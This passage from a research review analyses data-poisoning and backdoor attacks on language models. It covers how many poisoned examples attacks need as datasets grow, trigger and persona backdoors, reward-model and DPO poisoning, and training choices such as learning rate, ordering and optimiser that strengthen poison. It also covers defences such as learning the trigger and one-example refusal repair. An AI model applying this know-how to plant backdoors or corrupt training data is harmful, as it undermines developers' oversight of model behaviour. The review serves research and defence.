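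Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, giving attacker and defender the same number of examples. The defender's model learned to answer yes or no instead of copying the attacker's output. After training that included 10,000 examples with the trigger, each side's model had to separate new inputs with the trigger from those without it. The table shows how accurately each model did this; guessing would give 50%.

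| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one secret number in a list of 16 is large | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

If a few dozen examples can teach a model to respond to a phrase, a similar number should be enough for a defender to learn the phrase. But the defender needs representative inputs that contain the trigger, and these are hard to get because an attacker can make them rare. They might come from poisoned examples found in the training set, from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an incident.

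Kaneko also searched for strings that make the model produce the unwanted output. When the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. The search also required knowing the exact unwanted output. A developer who knows the harmful act but not the trigger can instead watch for the act, as the SilentCall monitor did with uploaded credentials.

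The theorem doesn't cover poisoned examples that have correct labels, inputs the attacker has optimised, or backdoors written directly into the weights. Working out the rule doesn't remove the backdoor, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether a model has one.

### Repairing a model with one example

A developer who suspects damage can also try to repair the model without finding the cause. Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026) that one safety example can be enough. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful examples, which raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on a single refusal of a general question about getting round security checks, and the rate fell to zero. Two other models returned to slightly below their original rates, and tests on ordinary tasks showed almost no loss of ability.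 GPT-4.1 also recovered, but OpenAI's service required at least ten examples.

The choice of example mattered. In a damaged Llama 2 model, general refusals cut the rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Adding more safety examples improved safety little and made the models worse at their tasks.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Most of the gradient from one refusal lies in a small number of directions, which largely overlap with those from a whole set of refusals and are nearly opposite to those from harmful examples. One general refusal can therefore have much the same effect as hundreds.

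The repair worked on one kind of hidden backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, then repaired them with the same refusal, which did not contain the trigger. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Poisoned, trigger absent | Poisoned, trigger present | Repaired, trigger absent | Repaired, trigger present |
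|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.5% | 82.4% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 58.2% | 92.7% | 9.1% | 10.6% |

This was a favourable case for the repair because the backdoor made the models answer harmful requests and the repair example taught them to refuse. The backdoors in Mistral and Qwen were also poorly hidden, since the poisoned models answered about half of harmful requests even without the trigger. It isn't obvious why training on a refusal would stop a model from praising a company, uploading credentials or misjudging stories when a trigger appears. Repairs that miss the trigger can even backfire, as untagged assistant answers did against the tagged Hitler persona.

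The repair also depends on the model's sensitivity to single examples, which attackers exploit too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training one of OpenAI's GPT models on ten harmful examples, for five passes and less than $0.20, broke its safety training. If one refusal can undo the effect of 100 harmful examples, the person who supplies the last training example may have more influence than everyone who contributed before. A developer who uses this repair should check that example at least as carefully as any in the original set.

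## How attack cost changes with the size of the set

Adding honest examples to a set increases the number of poisoned examples needed for some attacks but hardly changes it for others. To change the model's standards in general, an attacker usually has to control a roughly constant share of the examples that bear on them, so doubling those examples doubles the number the attacker must poison. A backdoor takes roughly the same number of poisoned examples however much honest data the set contains.

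### The cases side by side

In the table, "proved" figures follow exactly from the formulas of a simple model, and "measured" ones come from experiments. "Converted" figures are counts calculated by multiplying the percentage the researchers gave by the size of the dataset.

| Case | Size of set | What the attacker controlled | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Goal and outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
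| Linear regression in a prompt, Anwar and colleagues | Any | One label or input, without limits | 1 | 10% of 10, 1% of 100 | Forces any chosen answer | Proved |
| The same model with limited labels | 10 or 100 | Labels | 5 or 50 | 50% | Brings the prediction to zero | Proved |
| Nine-to-one preference for frankness | 10 or 1,000 pairs | Labels | 4 or 400 | 40% | Cancels the preference | Proved |
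| Two pairs about home addresses | 1,000 pairs | Labels | 2 | 0.2% | Reverses the standard | Proved |
| Film reviews in a prompt, Zhao and colleagues | About 12 | Text of demonstrations | More than 4 | Over a third | Success above 90% with the trigger | Measured |
| Hitler facts in a prompt, Berczi and colleagues | 6 | Every example | 6 | 100% | Persona in half of identity answers | Measured |
| Hitler facts in fine-tuning, Betley and colleagues | 3,090 | Whole examples | 90 | 2.9% | Persona appears with the right format | Measured |
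| Safety reward model, Wu and colleagues | About 30,000 pairs | Labels | 90 | 0.3% | One response outranks all others | Converted |
| Secret word, reward model, Rando and Tramèr | 42,500 pairs | Requests and labels | 210 | 0.5% | Often prefers the more harmful answer | Converted |
| Secret word, language model, Rando and Tramèr | 42,500 pairs | Requests and labels | 2,100 | 5% | Answers harmful requests | Converted |
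| DPO with a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,500 pairs | Requests and labels of influential pairs | 210 | 0.5% | More harmful answers with the trigger | Converted |
| DPO without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,500 pairs | Labels of influential pairs | Up to 10,600 | Up to 25% | More harmful answers in general | Converted |
| Gibberish after a phrase, Souly and colleagues | 12 to 260 billion tokens | Whole documents | 250 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | Works at every size | Measured |
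| Harmful requests, Souly and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 | Whole examples | 30 | 3% to 0.03% | Success of 76% to 80% | Fitted to measurements |
| German for one user, Clarke and colleagues | 100,500 | Whole examples | About 500 | 0.5% | Backdoor starts to appear | Measured |
| Uploading credentials, Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,500 to 3,900 | Whole examples | At least 750 | 19% to 49% | Success of at least 90% | Measured |
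| Chosen mention in poems, Sun and colleagues | About 1,000 | Whole examples | 10 | 1% | Success above 70% in the best settings | Measured |

Most rows differ in too many ways to compare directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues' two attacks are the closest to a fair comparison because they share a dataset, a training method and an aim. The attack without a trigger required up to 50 times as many flipped labels as the attack with one.

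### Percentages and counts

Several of these counts have to be calculated from percentages because researchers often report only the share of data that is poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers on attacks during training, 28 of which deal with how much data an attacker must poison. The review's form for recording each paper had an entry for the percentage of poisoned data, but none for the number of poisoned examples, the number of passes through the data or the learning rate.

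A percentage is enough to compare attacks on the same dataset. In one study that the review cites, an attack with false labels reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the data, while an attack with correct labels needed 1.5%, or about ten times as many examples.

Percentages of poisoned data can mislead when datasets differ in size. Fendley and colleagues contrast the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed with the 1% that was enough for Baumgärtner and colleagues, and suggest that better poison could make attacks on RLHF more effective. But Rando and Tramèr needed fewer poisoned examples, about 2,100 pairs compared with 3,500 for Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose dataset was eight times as large. Neither comparison shows which attack was more efficient, because the attacks had very different goals.

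The review gives only a count for another study, in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to bias a model beyond the subjects they covered. Some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that poison is hard to detect, and others use it to mean that the attacker poisons little of the data.

Souly and colleagues also complain that papers on fine-tuning often report the proportion of poisoned examples instead of the number. They add that none of the earlier fine-tuning studies they discuss tested how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether an attack that works with 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 would need 100 or 1,000 in a set of 100,000.

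### When honest examples bear on the same question

If each example has limited influence and many honest examples bear on the attacker's question, the attacker has to outweigh them. Cancelling the nine-to-one preference takes 40% of the labels in a set of any size. Kusaka and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips that implies the same growth for reward models with many fixed features:

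flips ≥ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / (largest |d|)

Each pair has its own d, which measures how far the attack changes that pair's label, excluding any part of the change that has no effect on the learned reward. If the dataset contained every pair m times, the sum would be m times as large and the largest d would stay the same, so the attacker would need at least m times as many flips. Adding pairs that share no features with the attack would add only zeros to the sum, so the bound would not change.

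General damage in pretraining also seems to depend on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training text, without a trigger, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share. In the simplest theory that power is two, because the poison moves the weights in proportion to its share, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that movement. Cutting the share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth.

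The powers that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. The researchers suggest that much of what the model learns comes from rare examples, so a method that limits the influence of extreme examples to keep out poison must also lose some of this information. In their solvable model, the power also depends on how much data there is for each feature. With a plausible tail parameter of 4, the power is 1.5 when data are plentiful and about 0.67 when they are not. Cutting the share of poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage a thousandfold in the first case and only about 22-fold in the second.

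A model's opinions can shift gradually in the same way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned comments in public discussions that favour one of two entities, such as competing products or people. In a model with 65 million parameters, the comments raised the share of answers preferring the favoured entity by 18.6 percentage points when they made up 0.1% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 3.0 points at 0.001%. The number of poisoned comments presumably fell along with their share of the tokens, so these figures cannot show which of the two matters. At the same share, the shift was roughly as large in larger models. If those models also trained on more text, as larger models usually do, this would suggest that the shift depends on the share of poisoned comments rather than their number.

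### When the honest data never contain the trigger

Clean examples without the trigger don't show the model what should follow it, so the attacker only needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the behaviour, as in the experiments with gibberish and harmful requests.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack with a different goal: making a fine-tuned model reproduce its training data almost word for word. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim copying stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% for one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% for another as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. However, 50 poisoned examples often worked about as well as larger numbers, so 100 may have been more than the attack needed. If so, the test could have missed a moderate rise in the minimum number of poisoned examples required.

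An attacker who wants to use a trigger usually has to write or edit examples. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset. That person could still exploit a rare subject such as home addresses.

Extreme dilution can weaken some backdoors. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data made their German backdoor less successful once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues saw little such decline with harmful requests, even though only about one update in 100 contained poison in their largest fine-tuning sets. The difference may come from the examples, because a harmful answer displays the behaviour openly, while the poison in the German experiment was lists of numbers.

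### Both results in one model

Both kinds of growth can occur in a reward model with two weights. One weight measures the preference for frankness over flattery, and the other measures how much a secret word changes that preference. Honest annotators compare the two styles without the word and prefer frankness nine times out of ten. The attacker either flips their labels or adds one pair that contains the word and favours flattery. Training adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the second weight to the total loss.

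| Honest pairs | Flips that cancel the general preference | Predicted chance that frankness wins when the word is present, after one poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 30% |

The honest pairs constrain the first weight but have no direct effect on the second, so one poisoned pair can reverse the preference whenever the word appears. The number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs therefore depends on how many honest examples bear on the same question, and a set of 100,000 may contain none. A single poisoned pair would have less effect if the developer added the same penalty to the average loss instead of the total. The penalty would then matter more relative to each pair as the set grew, so the attacker would need more poisoned pairs.

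This model explains why the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant, but its estimate of that number is far too low because its designer has already picked out the secret word as a feature. A language model has to learn which of many words, subjects and formats explains the unusual answer, and this took dozens or hundreds of examples in the experiments with trigger phrases.

### Personas and contrary examples

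Facts about a persona have little visible effect until they approach a threshold, and ordinary assistant answers can raise that threshold. The earlier worked example put it at six facts when nothing else was in the prompt. Suppose that each ordinary answer counts against the persona as strongly as a fact counts for it, and that both lose value at the same rate as they accumulate. With h ordinary answers, the threshold becomes

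facts needed = (2.45 + √h)²

| Ordinary answers | Facts needed for a 50% chance of the persona | Share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 32 | 76% |
| 100 | 155 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1,161 | 54% |

The attacker first has to overcome the model's bias against adopting the persona, which matters most in a short prompt. In a long prompt, the share of examples the attacker must poison approaches one half, as in a simple vote. This calculation assumes that the model weights every example equally. The threshold is much lower for an attacker who can separate the poison from the honest examples, as Berczi and colleagues did with formatting tags.

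### Sets of 5, 50, 500 and 50,000 examples

The next table applies some of these figures to sets of four sizes. The flip counts are for sets in which every pair bears on the same question and honest annotators agree nine times out of ten.

| Examples in the set | Share of one example | Flips that cancel the preference | 30 poisoned examples | 250 poisoned examples | 750 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
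| 5 | 20% | About 2 | More than the set | More than the set | More than the set |
| 50 | 2% | 20 | 60% | More than the set | More than the set |
| 500 | 0.2% | 200 | 6% | 50% | More than the set |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In a set of five, one poisoned example is 20% of the evidence. If the original labels split three to two, one flip can reverse the majority. If four agree, reversing it takes two flips, and if all five agree, it takes three. An attacker might also delete an example, which Fendley and colleagues describe as a little-studied form of poisoning. If the attacker deleted the only example of a refusal, the set would no longer demonstrate refusal, even though none of the remaining examples would be poisoned.

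These studies do not show that one or two examples can install a fine-tuned backdoor, because counts such as 250 or 750 exceed the size of many sets that developers use to specify a model's values. They did not test sets that small, so they don't rule it out either.

A high share cannot simply replace a high count. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of poison could produce a strong German backdoor in a large set and none in a small one. Their regression model gives the fraction of a trait that a model learns when p poisoned examples accompany h closely matching clean ones:

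fraction learned = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + h))

Here a and c describe how strongly training is biased against attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, poisoning 20% of the set gives a fraction of 0.07% for a set of five examples, 0.6% for 50, 5% for 500 and 84% for 50,000. The fraction cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p) however much clean data the developer adds, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. These constants suit an experiment in which the trait was invisible in the training data. An openly harmful answer might take far fewer examples.

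They also tested a set closer in size to LIMA, with 970 examples. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was instructed to care only about passing a test of its work, and it exploited a flaw in the test. When 194 examples (20%) were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the same instructions, up from 4.3% before training. When all 970 were poisoned, the rate was only 6.7%.

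In a set of 50,000 examples, thirty poisoned ones could be enough for a simple backdoor, and someone who read 1,000 examples chosen at random would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of them. Souly and colleagues argue that larger datasets also give attackers more opportunities to contribute. An annotator who supplies 1% of the examples controls five in a set of 500 and 500 in a set of 50,000.

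### Repeated passes and other training choices

Small sets usually need different training settings, which makes it hard to apply results from large ones. Souly and colleagues trained Llama for one pass, with 32 examples in each update. At that setting, a set of 15 examples would give the model only one update per pass, so a developer would normally make several passes, and the model would see any poisoned example again in each one. In 30 passes, it would see one poisoned example 30 times, the same total as seeing 30 different poisoned examples once each.

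Showing a model one poisoned example 30 times is unlikely to be equivalent to showing it 30 different ones. Harmful answers to different requests share little except the trigger and the compliance, which helps the model learn to connect the two. A model that sees one request 30 times may memorise the answer instead. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor was weaker after two passes at a lower poisoning rate than after one pass at a higher rate, and extra training on the German poison alone had no effect.

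Other results suggest that a few examples can have a large effect when training repeats them. Sun and colleagues' ten poisoned examples worked after six training passes, and Zhang and colleagues restored a damaged model's refusals by training it ten times on a single example. However, that model had learned to refuse before it was damaged, so the example may have revived an existing behavior. Teaching a new behavior that depends on an unfamiliar trigger could be much harder.

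The learning rate could matter as much as the number of passes. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, raising it reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A developer with only a few examples might choose a high learning rate to give them a noticeable effect, which would also strengthen the effect of any poisoned examples among them.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on their order in the training data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 examples worked very well but 20 did not. Spread through the data, 20 had a substantial effect. When less harmless training came before the poison at the end, fewer examples were enough. If the learning rate fell steadily during training, even poison that had worked at the end lost most of its effect. In a small set that the model sees many times, the poison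 returns in every pass, so its position would probably matter less.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can determine whether an attack works. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on the German poison, the backdoor appeared with AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's updates, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not.

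A direct test would cost little. Researchers could poison one or two examples in sets of five to 50, fine-tune models on those sets, and vary the number of passes and the learning rate. They would need to test the trigger on new requests to distinguish a backdoor from a memorised answer. They would also need to compare the results with those from clean sets of the same size.
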